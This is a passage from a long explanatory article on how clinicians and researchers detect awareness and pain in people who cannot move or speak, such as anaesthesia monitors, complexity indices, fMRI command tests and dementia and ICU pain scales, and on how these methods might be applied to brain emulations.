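Lempel-Ziv complexity, which measures how varied a signal is, classified none of the awake-paralysed segments as aware, though it would have looked almost perfect in an ordinary test. Alpha power classified 93% of them as aware. The spectral slope, which describes how quickly power falls as frequency rises, did much better when the researchers calculated it from low frequencies, where muscles contribute less.

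A little algebra shows why the ordinary test cannot reveal the fault. Suppose that an index has a baseline value of c, that awareness adds a, and that muscle activity adds m. Its values in the three states are then:

Awake and able to move: c + a + m

Awake and paralysed: c + a

Sedated and paralysed: c

Comparing the first state with the last gives a + m. If that total is large, the index appears to work, even if a is zero and the index measures only muscle activity. Collecting more data from these two states doesn't help, because awareness and muscle activity change together. Sedating people without paralysing them doesn't help either, since an anaesthetic relaxes the muscles by itself. Only the awake-paralysed state separates a from m. The drop from the first state to the second is m, and the drop from the second to the third is a.

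Average Lempel-Ziv complexity was 0.84 in awake volunteers, 0.62 when they were awake but paralysed, and 0.55 under propofol. Paralysis alone accounts for 0.22 of the 0.29 drop, or about three quarters, assuming the two effects add up. A cut-off halfway between the first and last values, at about 0.70, would misclassify the awake-paralysed volunteers as anaesthetised. Paralysis accounts for only about a tenth of the change in alpha power, which rises under propofol.

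Adding the missing state to the training data did not remove the errors. Some measures gave such similar values for awake-paralysed and sedated volunteers that the classifier could not reliably separate them. Retraining can therefore fail to fix a faulty index.

The results for individual measures are uncertain because the thousands of segments came from only six volunteers. Ten people had volunteered, but four could not tolerate having the breathing device inserted while awake. The 95% confidence interval for alpha power's result of 93% runs from 44% to 97%. For Lempel-Ziv complexity's result of 0%, it runs from 0% to 39%, so that measure's failure is much better established than alpha power's success.

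It is also unclear whether the volunteers were unconscious when sedated. Nobody could check with the cuff off, and the fact that all six later remembered nothing is weak evidence that they were. The doses suited deep sedation, not surgery. Four volunteers also received the opioid fentanyl, and one had already been given the antidote to the paralysing drug when the sedated recording began. If some volunteers were aware under sedation, a measure that classified them as unaware was wrong about the sedated state too.

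Halder and colleagues warn against treating alpha power as a general sign of awareness, because they tested it only with propofol, other anaesthetics affect it differently, and there is no obvious reason for alpha waves to matter for awareness. They also searched 55 measures and found some that did better than alpha power, mostly based on power between 1 and 20 Hz. With so many measures and so few people, a few would probably do well by luck, so these need testing on new volunteers.

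### Applying a monitor to an emulation

A laboratory could calculate the EEG that an emulated brain would produce at the forehead and feed it to a BIS monitor. If the emulation has no body, the signal will contain no muscle activity, and the monitor will probably show a low number, as it did with Schuller's volunteers, even if the emulation is as alert as the person it copies. The laboratory could add artificial muscle activity to make the signal more realistic, but Lichtenfeld's experiment suggests that this would raise the number whatever the brain was doing.

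The emulation's speed could distort the result even more. If it runs at a tenth of normal speed and the laboratory records it in real time, a 40 Hz rhythm appears at 4 Hz. The monitor would count it as a slow wave, a sign of deep anaesthesia. At ten times normal speed, slow waves between 1 and 4 Hz would appear between 10 and 40 Hz and could make a deeply unconscious brain look active. The laboratory would have to convert the recording to the emulation's own time before calculating anything.

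It would make more sense to build a new index directly from the activity of the emulated neurons, which avoids scalp electrodes and muscle interference. But that index could have the same fault in another form. Suppose researchers record 100 runs in which an emulated person walks and talks in a virtual body, and 100 in which they simulate the effects of a deep anaesthetic. A classifier trained on the recordings separates the two groups perfectly.

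Much of the brain activity in the active runs depends on having a working body. Neurons that command movement fire, and the emulation feels the floor under its feet, sees the scene shift with every step and hears its own voice. The classifier may have learned to detect any of these signals, and nobody would think of them as interference because they are real brain activity. If the laboratory then disconnects the body, the signals weaken or disappear, and the classifier may label the emulation inactive while it is awake and wondering why it cannot move.

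### The missing run with its output cut

To find out, the researchers need a third kind of run, in which the emulation is known to be active and only its output is cut, like a patient who is awake but paralysed. They need evidence other than the index that the emulation is active. If the emulation is of a person, they could keep one hand connected, as in the forearm technique, and ask questions just before and after the recording. They should leave the neurons that control that hand out of the index, or it might only detect the answers.

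The inactive runs must also be a fair comparison. A paused emulation has no activity, so even a useless index would detect the pause. A simulated anaesthetic or dreamless sleep is a harder test because the neurons keep firing. The output should be cut in these runs too, so that the only intended difference from the third kind of run is whether the emulation is active.

Researchers can cut the emulation's output to its body in two ways, and both are worth trying. In the first, they start the emulation from the same saved state as an earlier active run and replay the sensations its body produced then, but block its commands from reaching the body. If the program has no random element, the brain activity will be identical to that of the earlier run. Any change in the index would then mean that it depends on information from outside the brain model, such as the position of the virtual limbs.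 No experiment on a patient could keep brain activity exactly the same.

In the second version, the body stays still and the sensations of movement stop. The brain's activity will change, as it may in a paralysed patient. This version is closer to the silent emulations the laboratory wants to use the index on, so an index that passes only the first version isn't ready for them.

The researchers should fix the index and its cut-off before they look at any of these new runs. Suppose the cut-off is 60, and the index averages 90 in active runs with a working body and 30 in inactive runs. If it averages 85 when only the output is cut, the loss of movement has barely affected it. If it averages 35, it has mostly been measuring movement, however well it did in the original comparison. Averages alone are not enough, because even if the average were 65, above the cut-off, many individual runs would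 probably fall below it.

To pass, the index should therefore have to classify nearly all individual runs correctly, both active runs with their output cut and inactive runs. If only the active runs counted, an index that called every run active would pass. If the index recognises all of 59 active runs, the researchers can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in 20 (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05, by the same reasoning as for the 30 practice commands in the forearm test). This holds only if the runs are independent. Fifty-nine copies of one person from the same saved state could all share whatever makes the index work, so the runs should come from different emulated people doing different things. Few laboratories are likely to have that many emulated people, and with six, as in Halder's study, the true miss rate could still be more than a third even after a perfect result.

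In a fourth kind of run, corresponding to Lichtenfeld's experiment, the researchers would keep the brain inactive, move the virtual body with a separate program, and feed the resulting sensations into the brain. If the index rises above the cut-off while other measures still show the brain to be inactive, the index is responding to the body. This is a practical concern because the body model of Eon's fly already contains much of the machinery for walking.

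An index that passes the test could show that a silent emulation is active, but not whether it is comfortable, because the runs used to build the index differ in activity and need not differ in distress. An index of distress would need its own version of the test, comparing comfortable and distressed runs that are equally active and have their outputs cut off to the same extent.

The third kind of run may itself be distressing, as awake paralysis was for some of Schuller's volunteers. An emulated person should be able to refuse the run or ask to stop it, just as those volunteers could. Halder's team needed only two minutes of EEG from each state, so the runs can be short. An emulated mouse cannot consent, but the researchers could time the run for when a living mouse would be awake but sitting still, so that losing the use of its body interrupts as little as possible.

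## Testing brain activity without any movement

A depth-of-anaesthesia monitor records ongoing brain activity. Two other kinds of test try to provoke a response that can be detected in brain activity, so the patient doesn't have to move. In one, an examiner asks the patient to perform a mental task, such as imagining a game of tennis. The other uses a magnetic pulse and doesn't require the patient to understand or cooperate. Both have found possible signs of awareness in patients who seemed unaware, and both could in principle be adapted to an emulation with no working outputs.

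### Following a command in thought

In 2006 the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and his colleagues tested a 23-year-old woman who was still in a vegetative state five months after a brain injury. They scanned her brain with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow as a sign of neural activity, while asking her to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her home. According to *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury*, each task increased blood flow in distinct brain regions, much as it did in healthy volunteers.

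A 2010 experiment by Martin Monti, Owen and others makes it less likely that the word "tennis" triggers this activity without any awareness. Their patient had given no intelligible response in the five years since a traffic accident. Discover's *41 scans unlock hidden life in vegetative brains* describes how the team asked him simple questions, such as whether he had a brother. He was to imagine walking around his house for yes and playing tennis for no. The question mentions neither activity, so he had to understand it, know the answer and choose what to imagine. In Scientific American's *Brain scan allows unconscious patient to communicate*, Owen says doctors can misjudge such patients because the vegetative state is "a diagnosis made on lack of evidence".

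The first large fMRI study suggested that about 10% of vegetative patients could follow commands in this way, according to *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients*. *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024), the largest study so far, combined fMRI and EEG results from 353 patients at six centres. Of the 241 who did not visibly follow commands, 60 (25%) did so in their brain activity. Just over half of those 60 had already shown other signs of consciousness, such as following an object with their eyes. Among patients in a coma or vegetative state, the rate was about one in five (28 of 140, calculated from the published percentages).

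The same tests often missed patients who could follow commands at the bedside. Only 43 of 112 such patients (38%) passed an fMRI or EEG test. Even among healthy volunteers, the pass rate at some centres was as low as 70%.

Bodien and colleagues suggest several reasons why a scan can miss a patient who is able to follow instructions. Squeezing a hand takes a moment, but a patient in a scanner has to remember the instruction and keep imagining for minutes. Injured patients also drift in and out of alertness. And the researchers set strict statistical thresholds to avoid false positives, which makes real responses easier to miss.

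A failed test should therefore change an assessor's estimate only a little. Suppose an assessor gives a patient a 50% chance of being able to follow commands. If the test detects 38% of patients who can and wrongly passes 5% of those who cannot (an assumed figure), a failure lowers that probability to about 39%, and a pass raises it to about 88%.

The fMRI and EEG results also agreed little better than chance on which patients could follow commands, scoring between 0.02 and 0.04 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Either each method misses most of the patients who are following commands, or the two detect different things. The share of patients who passed without visibly responding ranged from 2% to 45% between centres, which used different tasks and recruited different kinds of patients.

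### Detecting an attempt to move

Attempted movements may be easier to detect than imagined ones. In *Detection of attempted movement from the EEG during neuromuscular block* (2015), Blokland, Spyrou and colleagues injected a paralysing drug into the right forearm of four awake volunteers and used a cuff to stop it spreading. This is the reverse of the isolated forearm technique. Once the hand was paralysed, the volunteers tried to move it for three seconds whenever they heard a cue.

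Certain brain rhythms over the motor cortex, between about 8 and 25 Hz, weaken when a person moves or tries to move, and rebound afterwards. A program trained on this pattern distinguished attempts to move from rest 81% of the time with 30 electrodes and 84% with nine, compared with 50% for guessing. Before the injection, when the volunteers only imagined moving, accuracy was about 70%, and barely above chance for one of them.

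The program still achieved 77–79% when the team trained it on real movements from before the injection, so an anaesthetist could calibrate such a monitor while the patient can still move. With about a minute of data for each decision, the program detected 87.5% of attempts without a false alarm.

However, these four people were fully awake and had received no anaesthetic. Most patients who wake during surgery have had some anaesthetic, but too little, and Blokland and colleagues warn that a low dose might change both the attempt to move and the background rhythms. They also accept that such an attempt may not be enough to show that someone is conscious.

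### From a magnetic pulse to a score

A person who can't hear or understand a request will fail any test that depends on one. The perturbational complexity index (PCI) avoids this problem by stimulating the cortex directly. *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior* (Casali, 2013) introduced the index, based on an idea shared by several theories that conscious experience requires brain areas to interact as a whole (integration) while each does something different (differentiation). The score should be high only if both are present.

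The researchers obtain it as follows:

1. They hold a coil against the head and deliver a brief magnetic pulse, which makes neurons in the cortex beneath it fire. They typically repeat this 150 to 200 times, about two seconds apart, while some 60 electrodes record the EEG.

2. They average the responses. Activity that the pulse did not cause varies from one repetition to the next and largely cancels out.

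3. They estimate which parts of the cortex produced the averaged signal and compare it with activity before the pulse. This gives a grid with a row for each point on the cortex and a column for each moment in the first 300 milliseconds. A cell contains a 1 if the pulse had a statistically significant effect at that point and moment, and a 0 if it did not.

4. They compress the grid with the Lempel-Ziv method, which counts how many different pieces are needed to build up a pattern. The harder the grid is to compress, the higher the score.

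5. They adjust the result for the share of ones in the grid.

Two short strings show how the compression works. Each has eight zeros and eight ones:

A: 0101010101010101

B: 0110100010101011

Read each string from the left, and end a piece at the first digit that makes it different from every sequence starting earlier in the string. An earlier sequence may overlap the piece. The strings then divide like this:

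A: 0 | 1 | 01010101010101

B: 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 0101 | 01011

String A has three pieces, because everything after the first two digits repeats what came before. String B has six. If A continued in the same way for a thousand digits, it would still have three pieces, while the number of pieces in an irregular string would keep growing.

If a grid has L cells and divides into c pieces, and a share p of its cells are ones, the score is:

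PCI = c log₂L / (L × H), where H = −p log₂p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With this adjustment, a very large random grid would score about 1. The formula isn't meaningful for strings as short as A and B.

Results from one of Casali's volunteers show why the score has to depend on both integration and differentiation. While the volunteer was awake, the pulse set off activity in one area after another, and the PCI was 0.51. During sleep, the same pulse caused only a brief response near the coil, and the score fell to 0.21. A stronger pulse during sleep produced a large wave across much of the cortex, but most areas responded in the same way, so the grid was easy to compress and the score was only 0.23.

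Random noise is also hard to compress, so a complexity measure that doesn't filter it out would give a noisy recording a high score. PCI has less of this problem because its averaging and statistical comparison remove most activity that the pulse did not cause, including muscle activity. Ongoing EEG isn't filtered this way, which helps explain why Lempel-Ziv complexity failed in Halder's experiment.

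The table shows Casali's results.

| State | People | PCI |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy and awake | 32 | 0.44–0.67 |
| Locked-in syndrome, communicating by eye movements | 2 | 0.51–0.62 |
| Communicating again after a minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.37–0.52 |
| Minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.32–0.49 |
| Non-rapid-eye-movement sleep | 6 | 0.18–0.28 |
| Midazolam, deep sedation | 6 | 0.23–0.31 |
| Propofol anaesthesia | 6 | 0.13–0.30 |
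| Xenon anaesthesia | 6 | 0.12–0.31 |
| Vegetative state | 6 | 0.19–0.31 |

Patients in a minimally conscious state show some signs of awareness, but not consistently. The two locked-in patients scored as high as healthy people even though they could move little more than their eyes.

### PCI in dreams and after brain injury

Waking people differ from sleeping people in many ways besides consciousness, so a stricter test uses people who are unresponsive but having an experience. One of Casali's volunteers had a PCI of 0.46, within the waking range, during rapid-eye-movement sleep, and reported a dream after waking up.

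In the study already mentioned, in which everyone dreamed on ketamine and nobody did on propofol or xenon, the researchers also measured PCI. *Dreaming during anaesthesia*, a review, reports that among the six people on each drug, PCI was about as high on ketamine as when they were awake, but low on propofol and xenon. All of them were unresponsive, so PCI was not just measuring responsiveness.

This is good evidence that PCI can detect disconnected consciousness, but it comes from 18 people. Later papers add less than they appear to, because some reanalyse the same recordings. For example, *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* uses data from earlier work on the same three drugs, with five people in each group.

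Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016), in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, found the best PCI cut-off using 150 people who could say whether they had been conscious. A PCI above 0.31 identified every conscious case and no unconscious one. The team chose the cut-off to fit those same people, so applying it to new patients was a fairer test. It identified 36 of 38 patients in a minimally conscious state (94.7%).

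Nine of 43 vegetative patients also scored above the cut-off. Casarotto and colleagues suggest that they may have a capacity for consciousness that their behaviour doesn't show. But the nine could also be false positives, and they can't report whether they are conscious. Researchers can therefore estimate the test's sensitivity in patients, but not its specificity.

In *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, a Moscow team (Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues, 2020) repeated the study with 24 patients and the same cut-off. Eleven of 12 minimally conscious patients scored above the cut-off, as did four of 11 vegetative patients. After six months, one of those four had progressed to a minimally conscious state, two had not improved, and the outcome of the fourth was unknown. The replication wasn't fully independent, because the team used the same make of equipment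 and Casarotto was one of the two people who analysed the data, though neither analyst knew the patients' diagnoses.

A low PCI can also result from where the researchers placed the coil. Stimulating damaged tissue produces no measurable response, so they try several sites and keep the highest score. Sinitsyn and colleagues could stimulate only one site in half their patients, so they think they may have underestimated some scores. In the 2016 study, 13 of the 43 vegetative patients showed no response to the pulse.

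### Sedated dreamers with low scores

The people who received propofol in the ketamine study described their experiences only after they had fully woken up. Because propofol impairs memory, some may have had dreams and forgotten them. In *A repeated awakening study exploring the capacity of complexity measures*, Bajwa, Nilsen and colleagues (2025) reduced this problem by waking people while they were still receiving the drug.

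Researchers sedated 20 volunteers so deeply that it took a shout and a firm squeeze of the shoulder muscle to rouse them. The researchers woke each volunteer up to three times and immediately asked what they had experienced. Volunteers reported an experience after 24 of the 52 awakenings and no experience after five. They gave no usable answer after the other 23. One volunteer talked about a dog and said "we were chased, it was very exciting".

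The team used a variant of PCI that has its own scale and counts how often the brain's response switches between states. They also measured the Lempel-Ziv complexity of ongoing EEG. The table gives the averages, with waking values from volunteers who had their eyes closed.

| Measure | Awake | Sedated, experience reported | Sedated, no experience reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCI variant | 53.6 | 21.7 | 27.3 |
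| Lempel-Ziv complexity | 0.309 | 0.278 | 0.270 |

Both measures fell sharply under sedation, but neither differed significantly between awakenings with and without a reported experience. The PCI variant was even slightly higher when people reported none.

With only five reports of no experience, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The researchers also recorded the PCI variant over several minutes and stopped a minute before waking the volunteer, so a dream in the last few seconds would not have affected it. The Lempel-Ziv recording covered the final minute, so that result is harder to dismiss. *EEG Lempel-Ziv complexity varies with sleep stage* (Aamodt, Nilsen and colleagues, 2023) similarly found that in ordinary sleep, complexity fell as sleep deepened but did not differ between awakenings with and without dreams in the same stage.

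Many of the volunteers in the propofol study were dreaming, yet their complexity scores were in the range that researchers usually associate with unconsciousness. This result does not depend on comparing 24 reports with five. Bajwa and colleagues conclude that low complexity alone does not justify calling a state unconscious. Some volunteers may have invented a dream when asked, but the team had told them repeatedly that a report of nothing was just as useful, and they did well on short tests of memory and of the tendency to make things up.

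This finding mainly weakens the evidence from low PCI scores, which an operator would like to rely on to rule out distress in a silent emulation. An emulation with a low score might be dreaming, and the dream could be a nightmare. High scores are still consistent with a capacity for consciousness.

A high score does not show whether an experience is pleasant. *Thermodynamics of consciousness* describes the dreams that people reported after ketamine as vivid and emotionally intense. Such dreams can be blissful or terrifying, and the calculation does not distinguish between the two. Bayne and colleagues argue more generally that complexity measures may reveal a capacity for consciousness but not what the experience is about. Being chased by a dog would frighten many people, but the volunteer found a chase exciting.

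### Isolated cortex and perfused pig brains

In 2020, little was known about activity in a hemisphere that surgeons had disconnected to treat epilepsy. Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, later studied ten children who had this kind of operation. Surgeons had disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven children and a large region at the back of one hemisphere in the other three. The researchers compared EEG recordings from before surgery with recordings made seven months to almost three years afterwards, while the children were awake.

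After surgery, slow waves below 2 Hz dominated the isolated cortex. The researchers also measured the spectral slope, using only frequencies up to 20 Hz to limit muscle interference, and compared it with the slope in 44 healthy children who were awake or asleep. The slope in the isolated cortex matched deep sleep, while the slope in the connected hemisphere matched wakefulness. The connected hemisphere had also lost its links to the other side, so the loss of input from the thalamus and other deep structures probably caused the sleep-like activity in the isolated cortex.

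The slow waves in the isolated cortex were smaller and slower than in normal deep sleep, and there were no spindles, the short bursts of faster activity that the thalamus generates. In healthy sleepers, small, shallow slow waves without spindles tend to go with reports of no experience. Colombo and colleagues therefore think that awareness in the isolated cortex is probably absent or reduced.

They call this support provisional, with good reason. In a survey they cite, people woken from the deepest stage of sleep reported no experience about 70% of the time and some experience the rest of the time. People with Angelman syndrome, a rare genetic condition, are conscious despite strong slow waves. Marcello Massimini, the senior researcher, says in Scientific American's *Can a severed brain remain conscious?* that using slow waves as a sign of unconsciousness is "not watertight". Earlier fMRI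 studies found that the isolated hemisphere's activity was still organised into familiar networks, including one active during daydreaming. But these networks also persist in deep sleep and under anaesthesia, so they are weak evidence of awareness.

The researchers did not measure PCI in these children. PCI might help settle the question, because it can detect consciousness even when slow waves are strong. However, Bayne and colleagues point out that stimulating an epilepsy-prone brain carries risks.

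An emulation of the cortex alone might also settle into slow waves if nothing replaces the missing input. Its operator could add artificial stimulation to test whether it can have experiences, but if that worked, the test would have created a conscious being with no body or senses. It would be safer to begin with recordings of the model as it already runs.

The 2019 experiment on pig brains shows how a treatment can hide what a brain is capable of. Some connections between neurons became active again, but the EEG showed no response, perhaps because the solution contained drugs that suppress neural firing. Bayne and colleagues mention earlier work in which researchers kept guinea pig brains cold but did not give them such drugs. Signals in those brains still travelled through chains of several neurons, and connections could still change in strength.

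A programmer might do something similar to an emulation, for example by making its neurons harder to excite to prevent seizures. A low complexity score would then describe the damped model, and could change if someone removed the damping. An assessor should therefore ask which settings suppress activity, and whether the test used the same ones as ordinary runs. Suppression can also be a safeguard. A laboratory that only wants to study how cells respond to a drug could keep activity across the brain too weak, on most theories, to support experience.

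### Asking an emulation to try to move

Suppose an operator is going to disconnect an emulated person's virtual body but leave their hearing intact. Beforehand, the operator records activity in the motor cortex while the person moves each hand, and trains a program to tell left from right. After disconnecting the body, the operator asks the person to try to move one hand or the other, in random order. Guessing would identify the correct hand in at least 15 of 20 attempts only about 2% of the time, so if the program does that well, it is unlikely to be luck.

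The operator can then ask the person to try to move the right hand if anything feels unpleasant and the left if nothing does, and later repeat the question with the hands swapped. The reply provides some evidence about distress, which a complexity score does not. Unlike the reserved hand described earlier, this method doesn't require any actual movement, so it could still work if the fault lies anywhere between the motor cortex and the muscles.

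The operator can record every neuron directly, without the delay of blood flow or blurring from the skull. That should make attempts to respond easier to detect, but it won't help if the emulation cannot understand the request, cannot concentrate or does not want to answer.

Unlike a patient, an emulation can be run twice from the same saved state. The operator could play a command in one run and, as a control, nonsense of the same length in the other. If the program has no random element, or uses the same random numbers in both runs, any difference in brain activity must come from the sounds. That difference might still reflect unconscious processing of language, so the operator should look for a sustained attempt to follow the command or a correct answer to a question.

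### Measuring the PCI of an emulation

Researchers can't easily tell exactly how much cortex a magnetic coil affects. The coil also clicks, so they play noise through earphones to stop the sound from causing a brain response. In an emulation, a program could activate only a chosen set of neurons and record the effect throughout the model without estimating where it arose.

Testing an emulation would not need hundreds of pulses either. The operator could run the emulation for 300 milliseconds with a pulse, restore the saved state and run it again without one. With everything else held constant, the difference between the runs is the effect of the pulse. Giving a patient 200 pulses takes about seven minutes, while the two runs would add only 0.6 seconds of experience. The shorter time matters if the emulation is in distress, because each rerun may repeat that distress.

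But this precision makes it harder to decide which differences to count. In a patient, the statistical comparison discards effects too small to stand out from the background. Two exact runs of an emulation have no background variation, so even the smallest effects show up, and in a network where small changes grow, one extra spike could soon alter the timing of neurons all over the brain. The operator would have to choose how large a difference counts as a 1 in the grid. That choice might determine the score, because a low threshold could fill the grid with tiny differences and a high one could leave it almost empty.

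The size of the grid also matters, because the cut-off of 0.31 comes from EEG recordings, not from individual neurons. A laboratory could calculate the signals that 60 electrodes would pick up from the emulated brain, add realistic noise and follow the original procedure. Even then, it would be unclear whether a human threshold applies to software.

Reruns also can't show whether the measure is right, since they would only repeat the same score. Researchers validated PCI by comparing its scores with what people said about their experiences, which they can't do for an emulation that has never been able to report anything.

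Suppose an operator runs an emulated person twice from the same state, once with the signals of a warm bath and once with those of scalding water, and the PCI is 0.5 both times. The score would suggest that the emulation has whatever capacity for consciousness PCI detects, but it would not show whether the scalding water hurts. To find that out, the operator would have to ask the emulation or, if it has no language, look for signs specific to pain.

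## Scoring pain without speech and testing the score by giving relief

When patients cannot speak, clinicians look for signs of pain such as a grimace, a groan or a clenched fist. They add these up into a score, and sometimes give a painkiller to see whether the score falls. Both methods depend on such signs, and a silent emulation may show none.

### What counts as pain

The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) revised its widely used definition of pain in 2020, after two years of argument over the wording (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020, *The Revised IASP definition of pain*). Pain is now defined as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" that either accompanies actual or potential tissue damage or resembles an experience that does. The 1979 definition covered experiences "described in terms of such damage", which seemed to leave out anyone unable to describe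 them. The new one drops that phrase. According to the accompanying notes, being unable to communicate does not rule out pain in a human or an animal, and pain should not be inferred from activity in sensory neurons alone.

During the revision, the philosopher Peter Singer and two colleagues told IASP's task force that the old definition conflated what it is to be in pain with how to tell whether someone is in pain. They suggested defining pain as an experience and listing its verbal, behavioural, physiological and neural signs separately. That separation suits an emulation because it might have the experience but lack most of the signs.

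IASP's notes mention humans and animals but not software. An emulation has no tissue to damage, so its pain could meet IASP's definition of pain only by resembling the pain of an injury. In *Paradoxes weaken the International Association for the Study of Pain definition*, Cohen, Weisman and Quintner object that IASP links pain to tissue damage and then allows exceptions. Any pain in an emulation would be such an exception.

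### Where to start when a patient cannot speak

No valid and reliable objective measure of pain exists, according to Herr, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *Pain Assessment in the Patient Unable to Self-Report*. They set out recommendations for the American Society for Pain Management Nursing, which wants nurses to combine several kinds of evidence in a fixed order. *Use of analgesics in acute stroke patients with inability to self-report pain* lists the steps:

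1. Ask the patient.
2. Look for possible causes of pain.
3. Observe the patient's behaviour.
4. Ask people who know the patient.
5. Try a painkiller.

Staff should first ask patients about their pain, even those who seem unable to answer. Up to 70% of intensive care patients cannot report their own pain, according to *Metric Anatomy of Pain*, a 2026 review. However, patients with a breathing tube can still use an ordinary pain scale if they can follow simple commands, according to *ICU Management & Practice* (2022). Staff create many of the barriers to reporting pain, for example by tying patients' hands. An operator makes the same mistake by scoring an emulated person's pain from outside when reconnecting one output would let the person answer.

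The second step needs no sign from the patient. A nursing reference from Skyscape advises nurses to assume that patients who have had surgery or have a painful disease are in pain, and to treat them accordingly. By the same reasoning, an emulated mouse that receives the signals of a painfully hot surface has a likely cause of pain, even if it shows no reaction.

Relatives can often tell when someone with dementia is in pain, because they know how that person normally behaves. The best informant for an emulated person might be the original person, if still alive, and for an emulated mouse it might be whoever handled the animal before the scan.

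### PAINAD, a scale for people with dementia

Pain Assessment in Advanced Dementia (PAINAD) is a scale for people who can no longer say whether they are in pain. An observer usually watches for five minutes and scores five items. The table is shortened from PrescQIPP's *Pain assessment in advanced dementia (PAINAD) scale*.

| Item | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing | Normal | Occasionally laboured, or briefly too fast | Noisy and laboured, or too fast for a long time |
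| Negative sounds | None | Occasional moan, or quiet complaining | Repeated calling out, loud moaning or crying |
| Face | Smiling or inexpressive | Sad, frightened or frowning | Grimacing |
| Body language | Relaxed | Tense, fidgeting or pacing | Rigid, fists clenched, pushing away or striking out |
| Consolability | No need to console | Voice or touch distracts or reassures | Nothing consoles |

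The total runs from 0 to 10. Researchers often treat a score of 2 or more as a sign of pain.

Warden, Hurley and Volicer (2003), in *Development and Psychometric Evaluation of the Pain Assessment in Advanced Dementia (PAINAD)*, tested the scale on 19 male American veterans. Their average score was 1.3 at rest, 1.0 during something pleasant, such as a visit or an old film, and 3.1 while staff washed or moved them. Two observers watching the same man gave similar scores, and scores at rest correlated well (0.76) with those from an older discomfort scale.

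None of this compares PAINAD scores with what the men felt, because they couldn't say. Washing can hurt someone with arthritis, but it can also frighten or annoy someone who does not understand what is happening. Warden and colleagues tell observers to rule out such explanations before reading the score as pain.

In practice, it can be hard to distinguish pain from other distress. Clinicians used PAINAD on 79 nursing-home residents with advanced dementia, and 39 scored above 2. After examining those 39 more closely, the clinicians judged that only 13 were in pain. The other 26 were mostly upset for other reasons, and often did not understand what was happening to them. *The Society for Pediatric Anesthesia recommendations for the use of opioids* similarly finds too little evidence that behaviour scales can distinguish pain from fear in children.

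Those 26 residents are false positives for someone choosing a painkiller, but someone checking for distress would want to know about all 39. An assessor of an emulation could therefore use a scale like PAINAD to screen broadly for distress, provided the report describes a high score as possible distress of unknown cause.

### Scales for patients on a ventilator

A patient with a breathing tube cannot groan, so intensive care staff use scales that score the patient's reaction to the ventilator instead of sounds. The two main scales are the Behavioral Pain Scale (BPS) and the Critical Care Pain Observation Tool (CPOT). The table combines the BPS items from Skyscape's *Behavioral Pain Scale (BPS)* with the CPOT items from Severgnini, Pelosi and colleagues' *Accuracy of Critical Care Pain Observation Tool and Behavioral Pain Scale* (2016).

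| Item | BPS | CPOT |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 1 relaxed, 2 partly tightened, 3 fully tightened, 4 grimacing | 0 relaxed, 1 tense, 2 grimacing |
| Movement | Arms: 1 still, 2 partly bent, 3 fully bent with fingers curled, 4 permanently pulled back | Whole body: 0 still, 1 protective, 2 restless |
| Muscle tension | Not scored | 0 relaxed, 1 tense, 2 very tense |
| Ventilator | 1 tolerates it, 2 coughs but mostly tolerates it, 3 fights it, 4 ventilation fails | 0 tolerates it, 1 coughs but tolerates it, 2 fights it |
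| Total | 3–12 | 0–8 |

Severgnini and colleagues scored 101 ventilated patients at an Italian hospital before, during and after routine nursing that included turning and washing. They counted a BPS of 3 or 4, or a CPOT of 0 to 2, as no pain. Both scores rose during the nursing and fell afterwards. Facial expression changed more than any other item.

Forty-one of the patients were conscious enough to mark their pain on a line, so the researchers could check the scales against their reports. During nursing, the BPS detected 63% of cases of pain and correctly ruled out pain in 92% of cases without it. The CPOT detected 77% of cases of pain but correctly ruled it out in only 71% of cases without it. The two scores added together detected 80% of cases of pain. Before nursing, while patients lay still, the CPOT detected pain in only a quarter of those who reported it.

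Even these results may overstate how well the scales work. The doctors who did the scoring knew when a patient was being turned, and may have expected to see pain. The other 60 patients were too deeply sedated or ill to answer, so their scores could not be compared with their own reports. Their scores also rose during nursing, which Severgnini and colleagues take as support for using the scales on unconscious patients, but a reflex grimace would raise the score even if the patient felt nothing. *Behavioral Pain Scale and Critical Care Pain Observation Tool for pain evaluation*, a review of earlier studies, found both scales valid for intubated patients but found no agreement on how to use them at different levels of sedation.

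### Letting software read the face

PainChek, a phone and tablet app, automates part of the scoring. It scans the face for three seconds and looks for nine movements linked to pain, such as tightened eyelids or a wrinkled nose. The user then answers yes or no to 33 other items about the person's voice, movement, behaviour, activity and body. Each sign counts for one point, so the automated part supplies at most nine of the 42 points. A total of 0 to 6 means no pain.

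In *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients*, Sampson, Davies and Vickerstaff (2025) tried the app on 63 people with dementia in two London hospitals. After patients had moved, PainChek and PAINAD scores agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.79. At rest the correlation was only 0.53, and the tools differed widely on how common pain was. PAINAD flagged 40% of the patients, while 86% of PainChek readings were "none". The study can't show which tool was more accurate, because it had no reports from the patients to compare the scores with.

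Agreement between observers can also look better than it is. Two people using PainChek on the same resting patient chose the same category 78% of the time. But two people who each picked "none" at random for 86% of patients would agree on "none" 74% of the time (0.86 × 0.86). After correcting for chance, agreement at rest was slight (0.15 on a scale where 1 is perfect).

The PainChek app could also score an emulation with a virtual face, but the facial expressions would have to depend on the emulated brain. In Eon's fly, separate controllers produce the detailed movements of the body. If an animator's program similarly gave an emulated person a calm resting face, PainChek would be scoring the program's output.

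### A lowest-possible score from a paralysed patient

Suppose a patient on a ventilator has had a full dose of a paralysing drug. A nurse changes the dressing on a deep wound and fills in the BPS. The face is relaxed (1), the arms are still (1) and the patient does not cough or fight the ventilator (1). The total is 3, the lowest possible score, so the patient appears comfortable on the chart.

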